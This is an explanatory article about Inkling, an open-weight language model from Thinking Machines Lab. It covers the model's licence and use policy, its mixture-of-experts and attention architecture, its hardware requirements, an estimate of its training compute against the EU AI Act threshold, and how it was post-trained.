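# Inkling, the first open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab

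## The release and the company behind it

Inkling is a large language model from Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco company that Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer of OpenAI, founded in February 2025. It takes in text, images and sound and answers in text. The company released it on July 15, 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its parameters (the numbers inside the model), run it on their own machines and change it. Thinking Machines Lab said Inkling has 975 billion parameters. The company acknowledged that stronger models existed and offered Inkling as a model for customers to adapt.

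Thinking Machines Lab published the weights, the full set of numbers that make up the model, on Hugging Face, where most makers of open models publish their work. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with few conditions. Customers who did not want to run the model themselves could use it at launch through Tinker, the company's paid service for training models further, or through Together AI, Fireworks, Modal, Databricks or Baseten. NVIDIA (2026), whose chips Thinking Machines had used for the training, opened a hosted trial the same day. The company also previewed Inkling-Small, a smaller model with 276 billion parameters. Its weights would follow after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

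Anyone may download Inkling, but running it takes data-centre equipment. The original files store each of the model's 975 billion parameters in 16 bits, in the BF16 format, for a total of nearly two terabytes. The company says running them requires at least two terabytes of memory on graphics chips, which means eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or sixteen of its H200s. A second set of files, in Nvidia's NVFP4 format, uses roughly four bits per parameter and reduces the requirement to 600 gigabytes, or four B300s. Baseten warned its own customers of "a substantial infrastructure footprint", and most people who use Inkling will do so on somebody else's machines.

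Hosts can also drop the model. Doubleword retired it on October 30, 2026, three and a half months after the release, and now recommends Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra instead, according to its *Inkling-NVFP4* page. One host's decision is weak evidence about demand. Unlike customers of a closed model, those who have a copy of Inkling's weights can move to another host or buy hardware to run it themselves.

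### Tokens, training and openness

A token is the unit a model reads or writes, such as a piece of a word, a patch of an image or a slice of sound. Inkling can process up to one million tokens at once. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so it uses about 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from raw data. Inkling's pretraining data was 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Post-training then shapes behaviour and skills, such as following instructions, using software tools, reasoning before answering and refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model for a particular task, style or customer, usually with far less data. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule,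 which allows comparisons between models if they are tested under the same conditions.

A closed model stays on servers that its maker controls or approves, and customers send it requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the two strongest models in most rows of Inkling's launch comparison, are closed. With an open-weight model, customers have the weights themselves. Open source is a stricter term. In software, it means that people get the human-readable code from which they can rebuild a program, and the nearest equivalent for a language model is the training data and the training code. Thinking Machines released neither for Inkling, so outsiders can inspect and alter the model but could not recreate it. The model card describes the origin of the data in two general sentences, which mention public sources, third parties and synthetic material.

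### The licence and the use policy

Apache 2.0 lets people use, change, sell and pass on the licensed material for any purpose, as long as they keep the legal notices. On the day of the release, however, Thinking Machines also published a *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), under which anyone who downloads the weights agrees to its terms. Many of the restrictions are expected, such as the bans on weapons of mass casualty, sexual content involving minors, and fraud. Others affect ordinary business. Users may not have the model make decisions without human involvement that affect a person's rights in employment, insurance, housing or health care. They also may not use it to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The policy covers modified versions, including a customer's fine-tuned copy. The company can revise the policy at any time and treats continued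 use as consent.

Users noticed the mismatch within days. One argued on Hugging Face that the company should either flag the extra terms in a NOTICE file, which Apache 2.0 provides for, or drop the Apache label. The same user thought that the policy must also apply to fine-tuned models and possibly to data that people generate with Inkling. The wording directly supports the claim about fine-tuned models, but the claim about generated data is doubtful, since the policy's definition of the materials includes weights, parameters, "associated materials" and modified versions, and does not mention outputs.

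Another user republished the files on a Hugging Face mirror page, *Inkling*, under Apache 2.0 alone, added the licence text missing from the original repository, and stated that the use policy was not a condition of downloading from there. The user did not rule out obligations under any separate agreement that a recipient might already have with Thinking Machines. The company states in the policy that the policy overrides Tinker's terms of use if the two conflict, but does not explain how it relates to Apache 2.0. Which document would prevail in a dispute is a question for lawyers, and a business that builds on Inkling would be prudent to assume that both apply. Hosts may also add their own terms. NVIDIA, for example, put its trial under two NVIDIA agreements and listed Apache 2.0 as "additional information".

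Inkling's licence is less restrictive than those of some other open-weight models. The licence for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can require an agreement with Moonshot before commercial use (Willison, 2026). Simon Willison, a developer and blogger writing twelve days after Inkling's release, credited Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight" and not trying to pass its licence off as open source.

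### The company before Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab started with about 30 researchers and engineers hired from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and other competitors. Its chief scientist is John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who later worked briefly at Anthropic. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It had raised about $2 billion from investors by July 2025. Two members of the founding team, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

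The company's first product was Tinker, a service for adapting existing models, which it announced on October 1, 2025 and opened to general use on December 12. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), a developer writes a training script as if for a single processor, and Tinker spreads the work over many graphics cards. For most of a year, until Thinking Machines released Inkling, customers used Tinker to train models from other companies, including Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen family.

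The second project explains much of Inkling's design. On May 11, 2026, the company previewed what it calls interaction models, which are meant to listen, watch and speak at the same time, without waiting for a turn to end. Responding that quickly leaves little time for reasoning, so the company runs two models together, as VentureBeat's *Is AI leaving the era of "turn-based" chat?* explains. A fast model, TML-Interaction-Small, keeps the conversation going. A slower background model reasons, browses the web or calls tools, and passes its results to the fast one, which works them into the conversation. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that only selected partners would get the preview, with a public release later in the year.

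In May the company did not disclose the design of the background model. In July it wrote that serving as the background model was "a major goal of Inkling's design", and that the role called for a model trained natively on sound and vision. Inkling therefore takes in audio and images the same way the interaction model does. The launch figures are for Inkling working alone and don't measure how well the two models perform together.

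Inkling may not be the first model that Thinking Machines trained from scratch, so it is safer to call it the first that the company released to the public. SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026) called it the first model that the company had fully trained from scratch, but VentureBeat had already reported in May that the components of TML-Interaction-Small, the model previewed that month, were trained together from scratch. The company's own phrase is "our first major training effort".

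### What "base" means

Thinking Machines described Inkling as "a good open-weights base for customization", and Willison called it a base model intended for fine-tuning on Tinker. Both meant a starting point for customers. Researchers often use "base model" more narrowly, for a model that has only been pretrained and not yet trained to hold a conversation or refuse a request.

Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling in two number formats, BF16 and NVFP4, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* lists the same two. Both contain the finished model, after post-training, and not a pretraining-only base model. Shortly after the release, a user asked on the discussion page of Hugging Face's *thinkingmachines/Inkling* whether the company would open the "base model weights", which fits with there being no pretraining-only version to download.

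Inkling can already follow instructions and use tools, which is convenient for most customers. But researchers cannot compare it with the version from before post-training, so they cannot easily tell which behaviors came from which stage. Anyone who fine-tunes Inkling also inherits those behaviors, including any it learned from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that supplied some of the example answers at the start of post-training.

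### What the company claimed

Thinking Machines Lab wrote in its announcement that Inkling "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed." On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, for example, the company reported 29.7% for Inkling without tools, compared with 40.1% for the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 and 53.3% for Claude Fable 5. Axios interpreted the release as a bet on customization rather than a race with OpenAI and Anthropic. This strategy makes commercial sense because a free model can bring paying customers to Tinker.

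The company emphasized Inkling's ability to handle several kinds of input, its efficient reasoning and its availability on Tinker, rather than its overall strength. Availability on Tinker does not set Inkling apart, because by August 2026 customers could also use Tinker to train Kimi K2.6, Nemotron and other open models. Some of these beat Inkling on many of the benchmarks in its launch table. The reasons to choose Inkling therefore have to be what it can do and how well it learns, and the company made four claims about these.

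Thinking Machines Lab claimed that Inkling was broadly competent and reasoned efficiently. The company trained it on coding, reasoning, tool use, instruction following, factual accuracy, vision and sound, without narrowing it to any one of them. Users can set how much effort the model puts into thinking, and the company reported that Inkling matched Nemotron 3 Ultra on Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work, with a third as many tokens. Outsiders with access to the model can check both claims.

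Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling posed no risk of material uplift, meaning significant extra help to someone who wants to do harm, "beyond what's already available in the open-weight ecosystem". This claim is relative to existing open models, so it will do little to reassure anyone who thinks those are already too dangerous. The company itself advised developers to put filters around Inkling.

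The claim that Inkling was well suited to adaptation mattered most to Thinking Machines' plans, but it had the least evidence behind it at launch. The company cited its own post-training as evidence that Inkling could learn quickly from fine-tuning. It also showed Inkling writing and running a training job on itself, with the aim of never using the letter "e". The job took about 27 minutes and passed its test. But a one-line program can check for a missing letter, and few customers have a goal so easy to score. Databricks told its clients that they could fine-tune Inkling on private code and internal documents for better accuracy, which would be a more realistic test of the claim.

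### The later models

Thinking Machines added three models to the family in the next four months, and Inkling 2 Mini was still the newest at the start of December 2026. Model names don't reliably indicate size across generations. For example, Inkling 2 Small has more than twice as many parameters as Inkling-Small.

- July 30, 2026: Inkling-Small, with 276 billion parameters in total and 12 billion active, came out with full weights, as the company announced in *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026).
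- November 5, 2026: Inkling 2 Small, with 594 billion in total and 17 billion active, opened on Tinker with closed weights; in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) the company planned an Apache 2.0 release of the weights for the following week, after outside safety testing.
- November 20, 2026: Inkling 2 Mini, which the company presented in *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) as an open-weight model for laptops, has about 26 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026).

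## What the published weights show about the architecture

The best evidence about Inkling's design is the set of files that Thinking Machines Lab put on Hugging Face. They include the weights and a short configuration file, which lists the number of layers, the size of each part and the other settings needed to run the model. A wrong setting would usually stop the weights from loading or turn the output into nonsense, so outsiders don't have to rely on the company's description of the design. They can also read every step of the calculation in the code that Hugging Face (2026) added to Transformers, its library for running models. The files are much weaker evidence about why the company chose this design, or whether it works better than the alternatives.

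### One token's path

Inkling looks up each token of text in a table of about 200,000 entries and gets a vector, which is a list of 6,144 numbers. The vector then goes through 66 layers in order. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token by itself. Each part computes a change to the vector and adds it to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every entry in the table, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

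Each layer in Inkling runs once per token. Thinking Machines Lab says the later Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times per token.

In 64 of the 66 layers, the feed-forward part is divided into experts, and each token passes through eight of them. The first two layers instead have one large feed-forward network exactly as wide as eight experts combined, so every layer does about the same amount of feed-forward arithmetic.

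### The router

Each of the 64 expert layers has 256 routed experts and two shared experts. A small component called the router picks six of the routed experts for each token, while the shared experts process every token. The routed experts become different during training because the router sends them different tokens, not because anyone assigns them subjects.

The router multiplies the token's vector by a learned vector for each of the 258 experts, which gives each expert a raw score z. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns each raw score into a number between 0 and 1, independently of the other experts' scores. Many older routers used the softmax function instead, which makes all the scores add up to one, so a higher score for one expert means lower scores for the rest.

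Next, the router adds a learned correction, the bias, to the score of each routed expert and picks the six highest totals. The bias has no further role. The router goes back to the original scores of the six chosen experts and the two shared ones and computes each expert's weight as

w_i = 8 · g · σ(z_i) / Σ σ(z_j)

where the sum covers all eight experts and g is a single learned number for the layer. If g is 1, the eight weights average 1. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds up the results. vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, follows the same rule in its own code.

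For a simpler example, suppose the router picks two of four routed experts and there is one shared expert. Three experts are then active, so the factor is 3 instead of 8, and g is 1.

| Expert | Score | Bias | Total for choosing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.55 | not chosen |
| C | 0.55 | +0.05 | 0.60 | 0.825 |
| D | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | not chosen |
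| Shared | 0.65 | none | always on | 0.975 |

B scores higher than C, but the biases reverse their order, so the router picks C. The scores of A, C and the shared expert add up to 2.00, so A's weight is 3 × 0.80 / 2.00, or 1.20.

The bias is meant to spread tokens more evenly across the experts. A router without correction tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which then improve faster and attract still more tokens, while the others learn little. The older remedy was an auxiliary loss, which penalises uneven use but also interferes with training the model to predict the next token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, popularised the bias as a replacement. During training, DeepSeek raised the bias of experts that received too few tokens and lowered it for those that received too many. Inkling's files contain the final bias values but not the rule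 that Thinking Machines used to adjust them.

Much of the rest also follows DeepSeek-V3, including the sigmoid scores and the 256 routed experts. Technical readers quoted by the newsletter Latent Space recognised the balancing method as DeepSeek's. But Inkling activates six routed experts instead of DeepSeek-V3's eight, and has two shared experts instead of one.

Inkling also differs from most designs in how it weights its shared experts. In most, including DeepSeek-V3, the router does not set the shared expert's weight, and that expert always counts in full. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Inkling, a Frontier Multimodal Model* (2026), by the group that maintains the serving program SGLang, explains that Inkling's shared and routed experts divide one fixed total weight. If the shared expert's score in the table rose from 0.65 to 0.95, A's weight would fall from 1.20 to 1.04,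 although A's score had not changed. The router can therefore give more weight to the shared experts for one token and to the specialised ones for the next.

The sizes in the configuration file can also be used to check the company's published parameter counts. One expert has about 57 million parameters, so a layer with 258 experts has 14.6 billion, and 64 such layers have 935 billion. Attention adds nearly 9 billion, and the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back add 2.5 billion. Including the two layers that have no experts, the total is about 947 billion, 3% below the published 975 billion. The total would be 975 billion if those two layers, the first in the model, also had experts, which may be how the company arrived at its figure. The published count of 41 billion active parameters matches the file.

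Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who writes about model architectures, calculated that Inkling uses about 4.2% of its parameters for each token. He compared it with GLM-5.2, which uses 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.5, which uses 32 billion of about a trillion. Inkling should therefore need about as much computation per token as GLM-5.2, but it needs memory for 231 billion more parameters.

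### Attention over a million tokens

In an attention layer, every token gets three short vectors called a query, a key and a value. To process a token, the layer compares its query with the keys of earlier tokens and gives more weight to the values whose keys match more closely. Each of Inkling's layers does this in parallel with 64 sets of queries, called heads. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store, the key-value cache, grows with the length of the input and can become larger than the model.

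Inkling's design limits the cache in two ways. First, most of its layers use sliding-window attention, in which a token can draw only on the most recent 512 tokens. Only in the global layers can a token draw on everything back to the start of the input. The configuration file on Hugging Face lists 55 sliding-window layers and 11 global ones, with one global layer after every five sliding-window layers. Second, several heads share each set of keys and values. The global layers have eight sets for their 64 query heads, and the sliding-window layers have 16.

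For each token, a global layer stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, that is 4,096 bytes, or about 45 kilobytes across the 11 global layers. For a full context of 1,048,576 tokens, the cache for these layers takes about 47 gigabytes. The sliding-window layers keep only 512 tokens each, so together they add less than a quarter of a gigabyte, however long the input is. If all 66 layers were global, the cache would take 283 gigabytes. If every head also had its own keys and values, it would take about 2.3 terabytes, which is more than the weights take.

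This design makes a context of a million tokens practical, but it still takes a lot of compute and memory. At the end of a full context, the model must still compare each new token with a million keys in each of the 11 global layers. LMSYS offers a version that stores keys and values in about half the space, which roughly doubles the number of tokens that fit in memory.

None of this is unusual for a large model in 2026. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model that also alternates local and global attention and uses sigmoid routing. The configuration can't show how well Inkling uses text from half a million tokens earlier. Thinking Machines Lab lists "degraded performance in long multi-turn conversations" among the model's limitations, so long contexts are worth testing before relying on them.

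### Relative positions

Matching queries with keys does not take word order into account, so without some extra signal, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would give a layer the same set of matches. Most current models add this signal with rotary position embeddings, or RoPE, which the explainer *How LLMs Scaled from 512 to 2M Context* (2025) describes as a rotation. The model turns each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the match between two tokens depends partly on the distance between them. When the input is longer than anything in training, the rotations go beyond the range that the model learned to handle. According to *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, this causes performance to break down.

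Inkling has no rotation. It adds a number for distance directly to the match between two tokens:

score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / 128 + b(i, i − j)

Here q_i is the query of the current token, k_j is the key of an earlier one, and b is a learned bias that depends on the current token and the distance to the earlier one. Each layer has 16 learned curves, each assigning a value to every distance. For each head, the layer computes 16 numbers from the current token's vector and uses them to mix the curves into one. A head could favour the previous token for one current token and a token twenty places back for another. In Hugging Face's code, the bias comes from a separate calculation on the current token's vector, and the earlier token contributes only its distance. Raschka instead describes the bias as computed from the query and key states.

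In the sliding-window layers, the curves cover the whole window of 512 tokens. In the global layers, they stop at 1,024 tokens and the bias is zero beyond that, which Raschka noted is easy to miss in the release post. A global layer therefore gets no direct signal about whether a passage was 5,000 or 500,000 tokens ago. The model would have to infer the order from the content or from traces that other layers left in the vectors.

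A plausible reason for this design is that if distant tokens carry no position signal, a very long input cannot produce one that the model wasn't trained on. Arcee's model has a similar feature, with rotary embeddings only in its local layers. That two companies made similar choices mildly supports the idea, but doesn't show how much Inkling gained from it.

Longer contexts also spread attention more thinly across tokens. To compensate, Inkling's global layers multiply the attention scores by 1 + 0.1 · ln(n / 128,000) from the 128,000th token onwards, where n is the token's position. The factor reaches about 1.21 at the end of a full context, which makes the strongest matches stand out a little more.

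### Short convolutions

Inkling's other unusual component mixes each token with its immediate neighbours. For each number in a token's vector, a short convolution takes the same number from the three tokens before it and computes

y_t = x_t + w_0 · x_t + w_1 · x_(t−1) + w_2 · x_(t−2) + w_3 · x_(t−3)

with four learned weights for each position in the vector. Every layer does this in four places: on the keys, on the values, on the output of attention and on the output of the feed-forward part. Hugging Face gives the intuition that the convolutions take care of very local patterns, such as words that belong together, and leave attention and the experts free for other work.

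The 264 convolutions have about 4 million parameters in total, less than a tenth as many as a single expert. They slow the model down if the software handles them naively. LMSYS merged some of them with neighbouring steps and measured a 5–8% gain in overall throughput. Technical readers quoted by Latent Space thought short convolutions were unusual at this scale.

Raschka's main criticism is that Thinking Machines published no ablations. In an ablation, researchers train the same model with and without one component and compare the results. Raschka wants ablations of the convolutions, the relative-position bias, and an extra normalisation step that Inkling applies right after looking up a token's vector. Without them, he argues, nobody outside the lab can say whether these choices improved quality, long-context behaviour, training stability or serving speed.

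The open weights don't show how much the convolutions help. Anyone can switch them off in the finished model, but the drop in output quality would mostly reflect how the other weights had adapted to them during training. A fair test requires training two models from the start, one with convolutions and one without. Outsiders could do that at a small scale, though the result might not hold at 975 billion parameters. Comparing Inkling with Inkling-Small wouldn't help, since the two have the same architecture.

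### The "Mamba-hybrid" label

Inkling has attention in all 66 layers, and its configuration contains no Mamba settings, so NVIDIA was wrong to describe it as "a Mamba-hybrid" on the page for its hosted trial. Further down, the same page lists the architecture as a transformer. Mamba is a kind of state-space layer, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of storing a key and a value for every token. NVIDIA does make Mamba hybrids. For *Nemotron-H* (2025), it replaced most of the attention layers in a transformer with Mamba layers.

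The mistake probably came from SGLang, the serving software used in NVIDIA's trial. Running a short convolution requires storing a few recent values, and SGLang keeps them in a part of memory that its developers built for Mamba models. LMSYS mentions this and adds that Inkling "has no SSM" (state-space model). NVIDIA's later reference page doesn't mention Mamba, and another NVIDIA guide correctly describes the model as a hybrid of local and global attention.

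The label matters when planning hardware because a Mamba layer's memory stays the same size however long the input is, while Inkling's cache grows by about 45 kilobytes with every token.

### Images and sound

Inkling has only a small converter for images and an even smaller one for sound. Both produce vectors of 6,144 numbers, the same size as its text vectors, and the model's 66 layers then process text, images and sound together. Many other models that accept images use a separate vision network, often with hundreds of millions of parameters or more, to analyse the picture before the language model receives it.

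The model cuts each image into patches of 40 by 40 pixels. Four small layers merge the pixels of each patch, first into blocks of 5 by 5, then 10 by 10, then the full patch, and the last step produces the patch's vector. The sizes in the configuration imply that the whole image converter has about 84 million parameters, roughly as many as one and a half experts. An image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels becomes about 1,300 patches. Cost rises quickly with image size, because doubling the width and height quadruples the number of patches. For its published tests, the company enlarged smaller images up to twofold, so customers who send such images at their original size may not get the same results.

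Inkling represents sound in a format called dMel, short for discretised mel spectrogram. A spectrogram shows how strong each band of frequencies is at each moment, and the mel scale spaces the bands roughly as human hearing does. Inkling's software divides a recording into 100-millisecond chunks, measures the strength of 80 bands in each chunk, and rounds each measurement to one of 16 levels. The model has a learned vector for every combination of band and level, 1,280 in all, and adds up the 80 that apply to get one vector for each chunk.

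At that rate, 20 minutes of audio takes 12,000 vectors, a little over 1% of the context, so a lack of space can't be why the company recommends keeping recordings under about 20 minutes. The reason may be that it trained the model mostly on shorter clips, but it has not published the clip lengths.

This simple input design leaves more of the image and audio processing to the main network. The files show only the path the data takes, so the vision and audio benchmarks are needed to judge how well Inkling does that processing.

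It is less clear whether Inkling supports video input. The company trained the model partly on video, and the image converter can combine two frames into one set of patches. The Hugging Face version of the model card mentions video when it describes the converter, but both versions of the card list only text, images and audio as inputs. NVIDIA lists video as an input in one of its guides, but Hugging Face's staff wrote that they had not evaluated video input and expected it to be useful mainly for later fine-tuning. Customers who need video would be safer training and testing the model for it themselves than relying on it as a finished feature.

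### Memory and hardware

The BF16 weights take up 1.95 terabytes, which is why the company sets a minimum of two terabytes of memory. An H200 has 141 gigabytes and a B300 has 288, and the company recommends enough chips to leave some room for the key-value cache and other working data.

| Files | Recommended chips | Total memory | Left after the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 B300 | 2.30 TB | about 350 GB |
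| BF16 | 16 H200 | 2.26 TB | about 310 GB |
| NVFP4 | 4 B300 | 1.15 TB | about 550 GB |
| NVFP4 | 8 H200 | 1.13 TB | about 530 GB |

Since a full context needs about 47 gigabytes, a BF16 system could hold at most six or seven at once. H200s usually come eight to a server, so the BF16 version on those chips also needs two servers joined by a fast connection.

Thinking Machines gives a minimum of 600 gigabytes of memory for the 4-bit version, although 975 billion parameters at half a byte each would take only 488. Part of the difference comes from the NVFP4 format, which stores an extra scaling number for every 16 parameters and so uses about 4.5 bits per parameter on average. The company also compressed only the routed experts. The shared experts and attention weights stay in BF16, according to vLLM, as does one entire expert layer, according to the software company Modular. Taking all this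 into account, the sizes in the configuration file give about 580 gigabytes for the weights, so a system with exactly 600 gigabytes of memory would have almost no space for long inputs.

A B300 can do arithmetic directly on 4-bit numbers, but an H200 cannot, so the software expands the expert weights to 16 bits as it needs them. The 4-bit files still save memory on an H200, but the arithmetic takes no less computation than with the BF16 files.

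The model can be compressed further, but with a large loss of accuracy. Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running and training models, produced a version that uses roughly one bit per parameter for much of the model. Hugging Face reports that it is 86% smaller than the original, which would be about 270 gigabytes, and that it keeps about 74% of what the post calls "top-1% accuracy". This version still needs far more memory than an ordinary desktop has. Inkling-Small is the better option for most people with limited hardware, since its 4-bit version needs 180 gigabytes and fits on one B300 or two H200s.

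Inkling's speed depends partly on eight extra layers that come with the model. These draft up to eight tokens ahead, and the main model checks the drafts in a single pass, which takes less time than producing the tokens one by one. With the right acceptance rule, drafting does not change the probabilities of the output. On four of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, vLLM measured 140 tokens per second for each user without drafting and 380 with it. LMSYS reported up to 171 on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, a family that includes the GB200 and the B300. The two results are hard to compare because the set-ups differed, and neither measures Inkling against a rival. Raschka asked for throughput tests against Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2 with the same hardware, number format and batch size, which would show whether Inkling's unusual parts make it cheaper or more expensive to run.

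## What the company disclosed about training

Outsiders can learn Inkling's design from its files, but for its training they rely on what Thinking Machines Lab chose or had to publish. Most of that information comes from a few paragraphs in the announcement and a five-page form required by EU law, the company's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026). The company described its methods fairly clearly but published few of the numbers behind them.

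### Pretraining

Thinking Machines Lab pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens. It trained the parts that handle images and sound from scratch along with the rest of the model, instead of attaching networks from older models.

The company pretrained Inkling with two optimisers, Muon for the large matrices and the older Adam for all other parameters. At each training step, an optimiser updates the parameters using the gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's prediction error.

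Adam adjusts each parameter separately, dividing the average of its recent gradients by their typical size so that parameters with small gradients still move at a reasonable speed. Muon adjusts a whole matrix at once. A raw update tends to change a matrix strongly in a few directions and barely at all in the rest, and Muon rescales it to be about equally strong in all of them. This only makes sense for matrices, so a model trained with Muon still needs something like Adam for its other parameters. Moonshot had used a similar combination a year earlier, when it trained Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon.

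The treatment of weight decay is less standard. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction d at each step, which keeps the weights from growing without limit. The company tied the strength of the decay to the square of the learning rate η, the number that sets the size of each update. A rough calculation shows why this could help. Muon and Adam both produce updates of roughly constant size u before the learning rate scales them. If the updates point in more or less unrelated directions, each one adds about η²u² to the squared size of the weights, while decay removes about 2d times that squared size. Growth and shrinkage balance when

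size² = η²u² / 2d

Usually d is proportional to the learning rate η, so the balance shifts as η changes. If η falls to a tenth of its peak late in training, the weights drift towards about a third of their earlier size. If d is proportional to η², the learning rate cancels out and the size stays the same. This fits the company's report that the overall size of the weights stayed stable across training runs of different lengths. This stability should make short trial runs a better guide to a long one, but the company published neither the trial runs nor the settings.

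Thinking Machines already had a better training recipe by the time it released Inkling. Inkling-Small matched Inkling on many benchmarks with less than a third of the active parameters. The company attributed this to improvements in the smaller model's pretraining data and recipe, but did not describe those improvements. Inkling's size is therefore a poor guide to what the company could do by July 2026.

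### An estimate of the training compute

Thinking Machines has not published how much computation it used, but anyone can estimate it from the published figures. For each token, a model does about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition), and training takes about four more to compute the gradient. For pretraining, that gives

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

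The formula uses active parameters because experts that a token skips add no computation. It also assumes that 45 trillion is the total number of tokens the model processed, including any repeats.

The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's research centre, describes both this kind of parameter-based estimate and a hardware-based one, which requires the number of chips, their speed and the running time. Thinking Machines named only the machines, NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 systems, which hold 72 graphics chips each. If we assume that every chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, 28 of these systems would need about nine weeks.

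Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities", and class it as posing systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. Inkling's estimate is only about 11% above that threshold, and the same formula would put the model below it with fewer than 40.7 trillion training tokens. The formula also slightly overcounts, because over a billion of the active parameters are in the token lookup table, which involves no arithmetic. Leaving the table out lowers the estimate to 1.07 × 10^25.

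Including other omitted computation would raise the figure. The formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers. Besides pretraining, the legal test also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Reinforcement learning probably adds little. If Inkling's 30 million rollouts averaged 20,000 tokens, generating them and training on them would take about 2 × 10^23 operations, less than 2% of the pretraining figure. At 100,000 tokens each, they would add 9%. On balance, Inkling probably crossed the threshold by a small margin.

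A company whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In the notification, it can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Thinking Machines would have a reasonable case, since it said that stronger models existed. Unless the Commission accepts the argument, the company must evaluate and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

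Neither Thinking Machines nor the Commission appears to have said publicly how much compute training Inkling took, or whether the company sent a notification. The EU form has no field for compute, so the figure's absence there is not evidence either way. The company named an EU representative in the form, which makers of open-source models need not appoint unless the model poses systemic risk. This is only weak evidence that the company considers Inkling such a model, because the exemption also requires a free licence without monetisation. Inkling's use policy could disqualify it, so the company may have named a representative as a precaution.

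The European Commission could not fine model makers until August 2, 2026, 18 days after Inkling's release. Fines can now reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Crossing the threshold would be weak evidence of how dangerous Inkling is. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the threshold dated from 2023 and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. Tens of models were expected to pass it within months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model in its data to exceed 10^26 operations, in February 2025. That is at least nine times the estimate for Inkling, and Grok-3 came 17 months earlier.

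Customers who fine-tune a model take on a provider's obligations only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original compute. Based on the estimate, that threshold would be about 3.7 × 10^24 operations for Inkling, far more than an ordinary fine-tuning job uses.

### Example answers from Kimi K2.5

Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Thinking Machines Lab took the examples from open-weight models "including Kimi K2.5" and did not name the others. A model that has only been pretrained rarely completes a task in the right form, so reinforcement learning would have few successes to reward. Training on worked examples first makes those successes more frequent.

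The company says this stage took a small fraction of the post-training compute. Its influence could still have been large, because the examples determined the behaviour that reinforcement learning started from. How much of Kimi's style or factual slant survived can't be inferred from the share of compute and would have to be tested. The use of Kimi also complicates the case for Inkling as an American alternative to Chinese models.

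Thinking Machines calls Inkling a model "trained from scratch", which is fair in that it did not copy the weights from another model. However, the company wrote in the EU form that its own and third-party models helped to generate, augment and evaluate synthetic data. It did not limit this statement to post-training, so other companies' models may have contributed to the pretraining data too.

### Thirty million rollouts

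Most of the post-training compute went into reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab had the model attempt tasks in mathematics, coding, tool use, vision, audio, conversation and safety, and adjusted it towards the attempts that scored well. The company ran more than 30 million rollouts, or complete attempts, over two long training runs. It also penalized the model for each token it used, which taught it to work at different levels of thinking effort.

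The process was asynchronous, meaning that some machines updated the weights while others were still generating rollouts. Because some rollouts take far longer than others, this reduces the time chips spend idle waiting for the slowest one. However, some rollouts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model, which can make training unstable. Thinking Machines says that training remained stable throughout.

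For tasks that need software tools, the company trained the model with various harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and randomly changed which tools were available and how the model had to call them. A model trained with only one set-up may learn its quirks and do worse with others. Varying the set-up is a sensible precaution for a model meant to run in customers' own systems, but the company gave no figures for its effect.

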